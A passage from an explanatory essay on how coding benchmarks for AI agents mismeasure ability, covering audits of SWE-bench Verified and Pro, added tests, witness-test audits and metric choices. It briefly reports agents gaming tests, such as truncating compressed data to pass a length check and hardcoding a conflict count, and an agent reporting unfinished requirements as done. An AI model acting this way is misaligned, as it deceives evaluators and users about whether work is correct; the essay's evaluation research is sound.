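An audit that did not start from failures gives a much lower rate. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 read the instructions, environment and grading of 5,041 tasks from 24 coding benchmarks. The agent reported a major flaw in 14.1% of them. That count includes broken environments and overly lenient tests, so the share with tests that reject correct work must be smaller. The agent flagged both the pylint and SymPy tasks without searching the web.

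The auditor's verdicts are far from certain, though. When an earlier version, built on Claude Opus 4.6, audited the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, it found 14 of the 21 problems the maintainers had independently decided to fix. Ten of its 24 findings did not clearly match any of those fixes, although some of the ten may be real problems the maintainers missed. Wang and colleagues also report that average performance on SWE-bench Verified rises by 9.9% when they drop the flagged tasks. Performance would rise if the flagged tests were unfair, but also if the auditor tended to mistake difficult tasks for flawed ones.

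These percentages are shares of tasks, so they don't give the chance that a correct patch fails. A flawed task's tests may reject nearly every correct patch or only a few. On the pylint task, the false rejection rate depends on how many agents happen to choose the name `get_annotation`. To measure this rate directly, someone would have to collect the failed patches and judge each one without relying on the tests.

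OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%, but that ceiling was not firm, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. If the ceiling did hold, the slow progress that led OpenAI to investigate would mean mainly that few passable tasks were left.

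### The same problem in SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised switching to SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Its builders tried to prevent mismatches between tests and instructions by giving each task a problem statement, a list of requirements that people wrote for the benchmark, and a description of any new interfaces, such as the names of functions the tests call. Scores on it then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

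In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project and the ability to run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

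The flaws fell into four main categories:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the implementation that the prompt does not specify. These are the "narrow" tests of the February audit.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. OpenAI had previously called these "wide" tests.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
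- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.

An agent can fail a test because it followed a misleading prompt exactly. One task asks for code that writes out the entries of a table of contents. The prompt specifies the format down to the individual space, and its example has one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two.

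The engineers were stricter than the agents and more likely to give a task several labels at once. This may be partly because the two groups counted different things as part of the instructions. The investigator agents could study nearby code to see whether a project's conventions settle a detail that the prompt leaves open, whereas the engineers started from the prompt, the tests and the gold patch. An engineer who joins a project learns many such conventions from its code, but can also ask a colleague which of two reasonable readings is right, which an agent attempting the task cannot do.

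Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither would have caught a flaw in the other 445. Such a filter may be especially likely to miss low-coverage tests, because they produce passes rather than suspicious failures.

### Passing a broken task

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 10.3 points of its score came from broken tasks:

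points from broken tasks ≥ score − share of sound tasks.

That is a minimum, which applies only if the model solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of them, it would get 63 points there and need 17.3 from the broken tasks, so it would have to pass more than half of those.

Low-coverage tests can explain some of this, since they make a task easier to pass. They were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. The calculation below assumes the model passed all of those tasks.

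| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Sound tasks | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Minimum points from broken tasks, at a score of 80.3% | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| Most that low-coverage tasks could supply | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Minimum points from other broken tasks | 3.6 | 5.0 |

So tasks that reviewers considered broken are often still passable. Even on these generous assumptions, the model passed about 26 to 36 tasks that they considered broken for other reasons, mostly because the tests require something the prompt doesn't mention or even contradicts.

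Sometimes the agent guesses the right name. Developers tend to choose conventional names, and OpenAI acknowledges that some models might think of creating a function called `get_annotation`. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) shows how common such successes are. It looks for names that the developers' patch defines and their tests use, or the reverse, because an agent has to match these names without having seen them. Without hints about the names, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 38 (55.9%) of 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks that had at least one new name of this kind.

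Some of those successes may have come from memory instead, and we can't tell from a pass alone. The clearest example is the `edit_only` parameter from the previous section. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter, decided to implement it, and wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A programmer who knew only the issue might have written an equally good solution with a different parameter name, and it would have failed.

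Over-specific tests therefore increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. On a fair task, a model that has memorized the fix may have less work to do, but a skilled model that hasn't can still pass. When the tests depend on an arbitrary name, having memorized that name can determine whether a model passes. OpenAI says it found evidence that models which have seen the problems are more likely to succeed for this reason, though it published only this one worked example. If the effect is common, differences between models' scores on these tasks partly reflect what was in their training data.

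### Repairing the instructions

One way to find out whether tests reject correct code is to add the missing requirement to the instructions and run the agents again. Dan and colleagues did this when they built their revised version of SWE-bench Pro. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the gold patch added, the instructions had to state that behaviour without explaining how the gold patch achieved it. The engineers did not loosen any test to fit an instruction, and they generally discarded tasks whose tests were at fault.

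They found unstated requirements in 141 of the 731 tasks, repaired 119 of these and discarded 22. In another 15 tasks, the instructions contradicted the tests. One repaired task, from the `vuls` project, asks for a scan of the applications on a Mac. In the hidden test, the program can't read the display name of an application at `Sample.app` and must report the name as `Sample`. The old instructions said to keep names exactly as the system returned them, except for trimming spaces, so agents reported `Sample.app` or an error text, and none passed. Once the instructions said to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems they compared solved the task.

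The same thing happened on a larger scale when the team followed up 27 repaired instructions. Eighteen belonged to tasks that every earlier configuration had failed, and all the leading systems now solve 15, so these agents could evidently do the work once they knew what was required.

Many of the repairs to the 141 tasks are short additions, such as an exact value or the order of some results, that agents may often have got right anyway, so the 141 tasks do not imply a failure rate of 19%. Most of the repairs also did not concern the wording. In 247 tasks, the main problem was in the grading program or the environment. For instance, the old grading program could not install the hidden tests if the agent had edited a sample file that the developers' test changes also touched. In one task, every correct solution had to update such a file. This conflict alone caused 44 failed runs across Claude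 Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and the same patches can pass under the repaired program. Some other tasks required a whole test file to pass, so any unrelated or unreliable test in that file could fail a correct patch.

To check the revised instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from them and pass the hidden tests. Passing is good evidence that the instructions contain enough information. They could still reveal too much, because giving away the solution would only make the tests easier to pass.

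*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* examines that risk. For a task in the server-management tool Ansible, a minimal hint gives the name of a new function, `get_best_parsable_locale`, the file it belongs in and the arguments it takes. A full hint, thirteen times as long, also gives the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, which are part of what the agent is supposed to work out. Either hint can raise scores, so a higher score does not show whether the hint removed an unfair obstacle or supplied the answer.

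The minimal hints raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 38 to 50 of the 68 tasks (73.5%). The names alone did not help it (37 tasks), which suggests that a function's location and how the tests call it matter at least as much as its name. The minimal hints also raised the scores of two weaker models, one from 7 to 20 tasks and the other from 2 to 10.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Each model had only one attempt per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved just 39 tasks with a fuller hint that included everything in the minimal one. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 72.1% with full descriptions in one layout and 27.9% with the same kinds of information in another. All three models improved with the minimal hints on SWE-bench Pro, so the hints probably had some real effect there. They made little difference on three other Python benchmarks.

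Hints about names also do not solve a large part of the problem. The paper argues that its method finds every name that can cause a false failure, but the warning text in the Django task and the missing `.app` rule are not names in the code.

### Does it help to write the specification for the benchmark?

The frequency of unstated requirements depends on where the tasks come from. In *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, the tests relied on at least one new name in 66 of 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, 44 of 142 tasks from FEA-Bench, which asks for new features, and 9 of 26 from SWE-rebench. The true shares are probably lower, since the comparison mostly left out tasks in which simpler methods found no names to disclose. Adding a feature usually means creating and naming new functions and classes, while a bug fix can often stay inside an existing function that the tests can call by its current name.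 The SymPy `kernS` task from the first section is a bug fix of this kind.

Some newer benchmarks write a specification to match the tests instead of relying on a user's issue. For *FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents extend the same feature in several stages, an AI agent reads the developers' patch and tests, then writes a description of the required behaviour and a separate contract listing the names, arguments, constants and error messages needed to use the feature. An automatic scan then looks for names that appear in the tests but not in the specification. After trial runs, the team still removed five tasks because their tests required unspecified behaviour.

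Tests written from the specification can also require more than it does. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark for building the server side of an application, uses one AI agent to propose additional tests and another to compare them with the written specification. The second agent rejected 113 proposed tests, most often because the first had read too much into the task or checked something the documents did not support.

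A test can even reject code for being better than the task requires. The BaxBench benchmark checks whether AI-written server code is functional and secure. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) found that BaxBench's functional tests use values that the task never states and that sometimes violate security requirements. For example, if a test creates an account with a very short password, a program that requires longer passwords will fail.

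*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses a stricter review. Three models from different companies read each specification and the hidden tests, but not the gold patch. A specification enters the benchmark only if all three judge that a competent engineer would have all the information needed to pass. The 4,404 accepted specifications include 575 for tasks that no agent had solved in blind attempts, so the reviewers did not treat a task as unfair just because every attempt had failed. But the specification writers and the reviewers had all seen the hidden tests. Someone who knows what a test requires can easily read that requirement into a vague sentence, so a blind solution like the one Dan and colleagues required is a stronger check.

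## How often do the tests accept wrong code?

In one SWE-bench task, the agent must make the plotting library seaborn fit a curve to data with missing x or y values. The developers' test tries only data with gaps in both x and y. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists no longer had the same length. It passed the test, but it still crashes when only x has a gap. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) exposed the error by adding a test with gaps in x alone.

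A false acceptance occurs when the tests pass wrong code. The review process for SWE-bench Verified did little to prevent this, because reviewers rated whether the tests were too strict, not whether they were too lenient. OpenAI later judged that the tests check too little in 4% to 9% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, but the share of tasks with weak tests doesn't show how many passing solutions are wrong.

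### Adding more tests

To find wrong code that a benchmark has accepted, researchers usually write more tests and see which passing solutions fail them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) did this for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and found a significant amount of wrong code that had counted as correct. For SWE-bench, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) inspected patches by hand. According to *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), excluding patches that had passed because of weak tests or because the issue gave away the solution lowered one agent's resolve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

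Yu, Zhu and colleagues automated the search by having GPT-4o write new tests for each task. Two of the researchers then examined every case where an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong. They also found that the grading program, which reads the results from the test log, misread entries that ran over two lines, sometimes mistaking a comment for the name of a test. A corrected version showed that 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified had passed by mistake.

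In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a system that adds stricter tests to the benchmark. It first writes tests that try to run every line connected to the gold patch. A language model then introduces subtle errors into the gold patch, and the system adds a test to catch any faulty version that still passes. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed on SWE-bench Verified, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's extra tests reject only 105 of the same patches, so estimates of how often the benchmark accepts wrong code depend heavily on how thorough the added tests are.

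The figure also depends on how strict the new tests are. When Yu, Cao and colleagues checked the tests they had added, they found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the gold patch that a correct solution need not share. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Without the 53 tasks, the figure would be 15.2%.

In one Django task, the agent has to pass the PostgreSQL password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't. All 25 passed the original test, which uses a text password, but failed a new test with a password that isn't text, such as a number. These failures don't prove that Django has to accept such a password.

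### Why different behaviour is not yet wrong behaviour

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran the rest of each project's tests, which SWE-bench leaves out. On average, 7.8% of each agent's passing patches failed at least one test that the gold patch passes. Counting those patches as failures lowers the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average.

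They then used differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares the results. For each patch, they gave a language model the agent's version, the gold patch and the surrounding code, and asked it to write a test that one version passes and the other fails. They ran each test 20 times on both versions to exclude unreliable tests, and found a real difference for 29.6% of the passing patches.

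The 29.6% of patches that differ from the gold patch aren't necessarily wrong, because a gold patch also contains choices that nobody asked for. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand, using the issue, the code and the tests. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't tell for the other 51, about two thirds.

One of the wrong patches is for SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, the library raised an error when creating ordinary points, wrongly reporting that their coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so the patched library also accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary. That is clearly an error, because the check used to catch them.

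One of the undecided patches is for the plotting library matplotlib. Saving a figure to disk failed because the figure was attached to a canvas, an object that Python can't save. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out, so the reloaded figure has none. With the gold patch, the canvas is still available after reloading. The only request in the issue is that saving should work, so there is no reason in it to prefer either result.

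Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11% of the passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six points. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. To narrow that range, someone has to decide what each task requires, because more tests can't settle it.

### Requirements, witnesses and the gold patch

Yao and colleagues build that decision into the definition of an error. For a given task, let B(T) be the behaviour that the benchmark's tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the prompt requires, and B(G) the behaviour of the gold patch. In a well-made task,

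B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

The tests check B(T), which is only part of B(P), the behavior the task requires. The gold patch's behavior, B(G), includes all of B(P) plus some optional behavior. A solution that passes is certain to be correct only within B(T), so any errors are in the rest of B(P). A correct solution can differ from the gold patch on anything in B(G) but outside B(P), such as what happens to matplotlib's canvas.

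To show that a passing solution is wrong, the method needs a *witness test*, which meets three conditions:

1. It checks something that the prompt states or clearly implies.
2. The gold patch passes it.
3. The submitted solution fails it.

Differential testing uses only the last two conditions, so it also catches harmless differences, which the first condition is meant to exclude. The second condition guards against tests in which a language model wrote the wrong expected result, since the gold patch would normally fail them.

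Real tasks don't always nest this way. In many of the broken tasks that OpenAI found, the tests require behaviour outside B(P). The audit can't identify correct solutions that fail those tests, because it covers only solutions that passed. The gold patch can also miss a requirement, in which case a test for that requirement violates the second condition and the audit discards the test, even though the submission may be wrong.

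### An audit from start to finish

Navidrome is a music server, and one SWE-bench Pro task asks the agent to make it keep track of the image files for each album, so that apps can show alternative covers. The prompt says that the database must get a new column for the image paths. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a solution that passed. The audit by Yao and colleagues uses two agents, an auditor and a reviewer, and goes as follows:

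1. The auditor sets up three copies of the project: one with the submission, one with the gold patch and one with neither. Any benchmark test that passes on the third copy tells nothing about the submission.
2. It splits the prompt into separate requirements and notes which of them the benchmark tests. For Navidrome, the benchmark runs a single test, and the only assertion that the developers changed checks that a folder scan finds the file `cover.jpg`. Seven of the eight requirements are untested.
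3. It examines the submission for code that the tests never run, for signs of cheating and for ordinary defects. The tests had run only 6.7% of the added lines. GPT-5.6 Sol had given the program's album record a field for the image paths but had never created the database column.
4. It writes a test for each suspected defect. This one builds a temporary database with Navidrome's own set-up code and looks for the column. The gold patch passes and the submission fails.
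5. It writes a report that explains the defect, cites the requirement and says why the benchmark missed it.
6. The reviewer reads the new tests with the prompt as its only authority on what the task requires, and labels each one valid, questionable or invalid. A single valid test that the submission fails is enough to refute it.

Navidrome's existing database tests also fail on this submission, with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark doesn't run them. Wang, Pradel and Liu found the same gap in SWE-bench Verified.

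### Results on five benchmarks

The team audited every passing run on tasks from five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of the 4,487 runs, or 34.4%. Two were SWE-bench benchmarks. The other three, DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, are newer and have tests that people wrote specifically for them. The audit covered DeepSWE's 113 original tasks in five programming languages, 13 coding tasks from SkillsBench, and 2 of the 20 long projects in SWE-Marathon.

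| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Refuted share of passes | Resolve rate before and after | Share of wrong solutions that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% | 27% |
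| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% | 23% |

Four fifths of the refutations come from DeepSWE, so the overall figure of 34.4% mostly describes that one benchmark. DeepSWE's passing runs come from only 113 tasks, about 25 runs per task, and runs on the same task often share a defect. The SWE-Marathon figure is based on two tasks, so it deserves little weight.

On every benchmark, the tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong solutions. Yao and colleagues don't report this share, but the last column of the table calculates it from their counts. It divides the refuted passes by all the wrong solutions, meaning the refuted passes plus the runs that failed in the first place. The DeepSWE tests, which were written specially for the benchmark, did worse than tests that developers wrote for their own fixes, but the counts suggest that they are not much more likely to accept wrong code.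 Yao and colleagues correctly conclude that careful test design doesn't remove the problem.

The refuted share of passes differs so much because the agents were wrong more often on some benchmarks. Suppose tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, about 6 of the 81 passes are wrong, or 8%. If only 25 are correct, about 19 of the 44 passes are wrong, or 43%. In the table, the refuted share rises steadily as the resolve rate falls. So a pass is weaker evidence of correct code on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, even if the tests are equally good.

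The last column counts every failed run as a wrong solution. Where the tests reject correct solutions, as they often do on SWE-bench Pro, the true share of wrong solutions that pass is higher than the table shows.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. The auditor's instructions tell it to expect 15 to 60 separate requirements in a typical task. If an agent meets each untested requirement with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance that it violates at least one of n is

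1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 8% for 4 requirements and 45% for 30. A short bug report contains few requirements that a solution could violate.

The benchmarks also differ in the models and harnesses used. All the SWE-bench runs came from GPT-5.6 Sol in one simple harness, while the others were published runs by various Claude, GPT and Gemini models in several harnesses. Memory may also have helped solutions on SWE-bench Verified pass the audit, because a model that reproduces a remembered gold patch also reproduces the behaviour that the tests don't check. These results can't separate the effect of the tests from the effects of the tasks and the models.

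### How far to trust the refutations

Anyone can rerun a witness test, so there is little doubt that a refuted solution fails it. It is less certain that the prompt requires the behaviour being tested. GPT-5.5 does the whole audit, including the review, so the reviewer may well misread a prompt in the same way as the auditor. None of the paper's four experiments compares the verdicts with those of human engineers.

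Some refutations are also much more serious than others. A DeepSWE task for the Python web library httpx asks for a cookie store, and the prompt says the program may send cookies marked "Secure" only over HTTPS. One agent's solution also sent them over encrypted WebSocket connections, as web browsers do. That violates the prompt as written, so the audit refuted the run. This refutation counts the same as the one for the Navidrome submission, which can't save any image paths.

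Unclear prompts are a bigger problem. In one task, the agent has to add a flag to a text display to indicate whether the view is following the newest entries. The prompt doesn't specify the flag's value when the view is at the end but automatic scrolling is off. The gold patch sets it to false, while all 30 audited runs set it to true, which is just as sensible.

Yao and colleagues handle such cases by treating stated and implied requirements differently. If the prompt states a requirement, they count every run that violates it as wrong. If the prompt only implies the requirement, and most models that passed the task ignored it, they blame the prompt and don't count any run as wrong for ignoring it. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one unclear requirement.

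The rule is rough, as the paper notes. Models might ignore a clear requirement because their training rewarded them only for passing tests, or they might all misread the prompt the same way. The rule also works badly with a single model. On the two SWE-bench benchmarks, it would excuse GPT-5.6 Sol for any implied requirement that the model missed in all its passing runs on a task. That could be another reason so few runs on SWE-bench Verified were refuted.

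In a cheaper version of the audit, an agent first writes tests for each task to cover gaps it can see in the benchmark's own tests. The system then audits up to three randomly chosen runs per task and tries every witness it finds on all the other passing runs. On the three newer benchmarks, this cost about $4,000, 85% less than auditing each run separately. It refuted 72.4% of the runs that the full audit had refuted. But it refuted 1,863 runs in total, compared with the full audit's 1,265, and only 49.2% of its refutations matched the full audit's.

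A valid witness concerns the task rather than one run, so it should refute every run that fails it. The version of the audit that uses shared tests refuted about 950 runs that the full audit had not. Either the full audit missed real defects in those runs and its figures are too low, or many of the shared tests are unfair. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear prompts, which suggests that the tests are unfair. That would also cast doubt on the full audit, since most of the shared tests came from the same auditing procedure. Of the passing runs on these three benchmarks, 31% are wrong if only the refutations that both versions agree on are right, and 75% are wrong if all the refutations by either version are right. The full audit's own figure is 43%.

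The corrected resolve rates exclude wrong solutions that passed the tests, but they don't add back correct ones that the tests rejected. OpenAI found many over-strict tests in SWE-bench Pro, so the corrected 36.4% on that benchmark could be well below the share of solutions that were correct.

It would help to run the same audit on solutions by experienced engineers who had seen only the prompt. If it also refuted a third of those, the agents' results would mainly reflect how strict the audit is.

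### Overlooked cases, exploited tests and lucky passes

A wrong solution can pass when the agent makes an ordinary programming mistake that the tests don't catch. The prompt for the httpx task requires the new cookie store to work wherever the library accepts cookies. The benchmark's tests supply it only when they create a client, the object that sends requests. Nine of the 42 passing solutions crash when a user supplies the store for a single request instead, because the agents handled it in one place and forgot another.

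In other cases the agent exploits a weak test. One DeepSWE task required compressed data to be smaller than a reference version. An agent wrote code that cut off the end of the data whenever it was too long, and added a comment about forcing it to be smaller. Nobody could decompress the result, but the test compared only the lengths.

The agent's aim is often less obvious. In a task for the website Open Library, the solution had to count the records it couldn't move because of a conflict. One agent's code always reported one, and the test happened to contain exactly one conflict. The agent may have written the code to fit the test, or it may have misunderstood the prompt, which describes a conflict as "one failure". Yao and colleagues file this case under reward hacking, the usual name for exploiting the way a task is scored, but say they make no claim about the model's intent. The score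 rises by the same amount either way, but the difference matters for predicting how an agent will behave elsewhere, especially when it can run the tests while it works and see what passes.

Some researchers also distrust passes that an agent reached in a disorderly way. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, analysed 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their software labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then combines several successful runs on the same task into a map of known routes to a solution, and scores other runs on how closely they follow the map and how orderly they are. They call a passing run with a low score a "Lucky Pass". Of the passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes, and the rate varied by model from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

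Most lucky passes are not evidence that the tests accepted wrong code. In 42 of them, the agent repeated the same steps or made similar attempts until something worked. In 19, it made a quick fix and never checked it, and in 5 it explored for far too long. GPT-4.1 ran the tests successfully at step 43 of one Django task, then spent another 57 steps looking through the same folders. In all these cases the final patch can still be correct, though the agent wasted money or took a risk. Another 15 runs scored badly only because they took an unusual but valid route.

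In the remaining 41 runs, 3.6% of all the passes, the agent seems to have made only part of the fix. Sahoo and colleagues labeled these runs only by comparing the agent's steps with those of other runs, and didn't test the patches any further.

One task, from the Python library Requests, accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. According to the paper, two of the agents that passed it never edited the library. One only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and the other spent 34 steps reading and searching. Either the software missed an edit in the logs, or the tests passed on unrepaired code. Running the tests on the original project, as TestJack does with its third copy, would show which happened.

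## How much of a score depends on the metric, the sample and the setup?

Even if every test gave the right verdict, a benchmark score would still depend on how the benchmark adds up the results, which tasks it happens to contain, and the conditions the agent worked under.

### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

The best-known argument about metrics concerns "emergent abilities", skills such as arithmetic that small language models seem to lack entirely and larger ones seem to acquire all at once. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

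A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose that the chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If the metric gives credit only when all L tokens are right, and each token is right or wrong independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p). Take an answer with 20 parts. When p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the number of wrong parts falls from 2 to 0.2, and the chance that the whole answer is right goes from 12% to 82%. Someone who sees only the second pair of numbers might think that the model had suddenly learned something.

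Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models of the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, performance on the longer answers showed the familiar jump as models grew. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved steadily with size. On a larger test set, small models that had seemed unable to do the problems got a few completely right, too few for a small test set to detect. The researchers also found that over 92% of a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other scores only whether the model's top choice was correct.

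Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer and colleagues' work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that the abilities "evaporate" under other metrics. It also objects that part of the BIG-Bench analysis set a very high threshold for counting a change as abrupt. That objection doesn't affect the 92% figure, which relies on another researcher's list. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that models may have real emergent abilities, and that the best metric depends on what people want. A calculator that gets 90% of its digits right is useless to most people, so for them the jump from 12% to 82% is the change that matters.

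The formula also assumes independence, which the paper admits is false. If an agent gets 90% of 20 parts right on average, the share of attempts with everything right could be almost anything:

- If every attempt has exactly two wrong parts, no attempt succeeds.
- If the parts are independent and equally hard, 12% succeed.
- If the agent gets every part right with certainty on half the tasks, and each part right 80% of the time on the other half, 51% succeed.
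- If the parts of each task always succeed or fail together, 90% succeed.

In coding, failures tend to come in groups. One missing function can make a whole test file fail, as in the pylint task, and a program that doesn't compile fails everything. Early mistakes also block later work. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), which scores long command-line tasks step by step, found that most of them stall before they are 30% complete. The 12% is therefore a poor prediction for any real benchmark, but the share of parts an agent gets right is still a weak guide to how often it finishes whole tasks.

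### Tests passed and tasks finished

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, played by a language model, and gives it one of 101 development assignments, each in a different real project. The agent starts with a short handoff note and has to find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and searching documents, chats and old code changes. Then it has to write the code. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of production code across 60 files, and the agent has eight hours. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

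| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The team then gave two of the models all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra's share of passed tests rose to almost 79%, but it completed no more assignments than before. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, takes this as proof that missing information wasn't the problem. The completion count can't show that. If an assignment had only 20 independent parts, an agent that got 63% of them right would finish about one assignment in 10,000, and an agent that got 79% right would still finish fewer than one in 100. A large improvement in the code can leave an all-or-nothing score where it was. (That the agents finished seven or eight at all suggests that some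 assignments were much easier for them than the rest, or that the tests fail in groups.)

The team's closer look at Claude Opus 5.5 provides better evidence that missing information isn't the only problem. The model obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it often failed to follow up when a colleague asked it to wait. But of the failed tests that the team could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though the model knew the requirement. It also reported 826 requirements as finished, and 255 of those failed their tests. Someone has to find those 255 before using the code, and a 64% test pass rate doesn't identify them.

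The share of tests passed is meaningless if most of the tests pass before the agent starts. On a SWE-bench task with the median numbers of tests, an agent that changes nothing would pass 51 of 52. SWE-CoWork's 63% avoids this problem because it counts only fail-to-pass tests. The share also counts every test equally, so ten tests of a trivial feature add ten times as much to the score as one test of a difficult feature.

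*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) deals with these problems by reporting more than one measure. In this benchmark, which Vetto adapted, agents must rebuild 200 programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite. The main measure is the resolve rate. The second, "% Almost", is the share of tasks on which the new program passes at least 95% of the tests. When the paper came out in May 2026, none of the nine models had fully solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 almost solved 3.0% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 2.5%, a difference of one task.

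The strict measure is very demanding because the median task has 770 tests. An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass them all less than half the time. The strict measure also couldn't rank the nine models, since they all scored zero. But the "almost" measure is lenient, because a program can fail 38 of 770 tests and still qualify, and those 38 might all concern the one feature a user needs. Yang and colleagues also compute the average share of tests passed, but recommend it only for comparing models. A single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so the share doesn't reliably track how much of the program works. Vetto's version of the benchmark removes duplicate tests so that an agent doesn't get credit repeatedly for the same thing.

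A strict metric doesn't have to produce low scores. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), an agent does a day of office work in a simulated company, and the day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

The best measure depends on who will use the work. A company that wants to hand over an assignment and deploy the result needs to know the completion rate. A developer who plans to finish the job anyway can benefit from a partial solution, although the share of tests passed is only a rough guide to how much work remains. On tasks that no model can finish yet, the completion rate stays at zero, so only partial credit can show progress.

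### One try, several tries, every try

Agents don't behave the same way each time, so the same model can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Suppose it succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. Its success rate for a single try is 30%. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten runs. At least one run succeeded in 24 of these pairs, or 53%, and both succeeded in 3 pairs, or 7%. In general, with c successes in n runs, the estimates for k tries are

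success in at least one of k tries = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

success in all k tries = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

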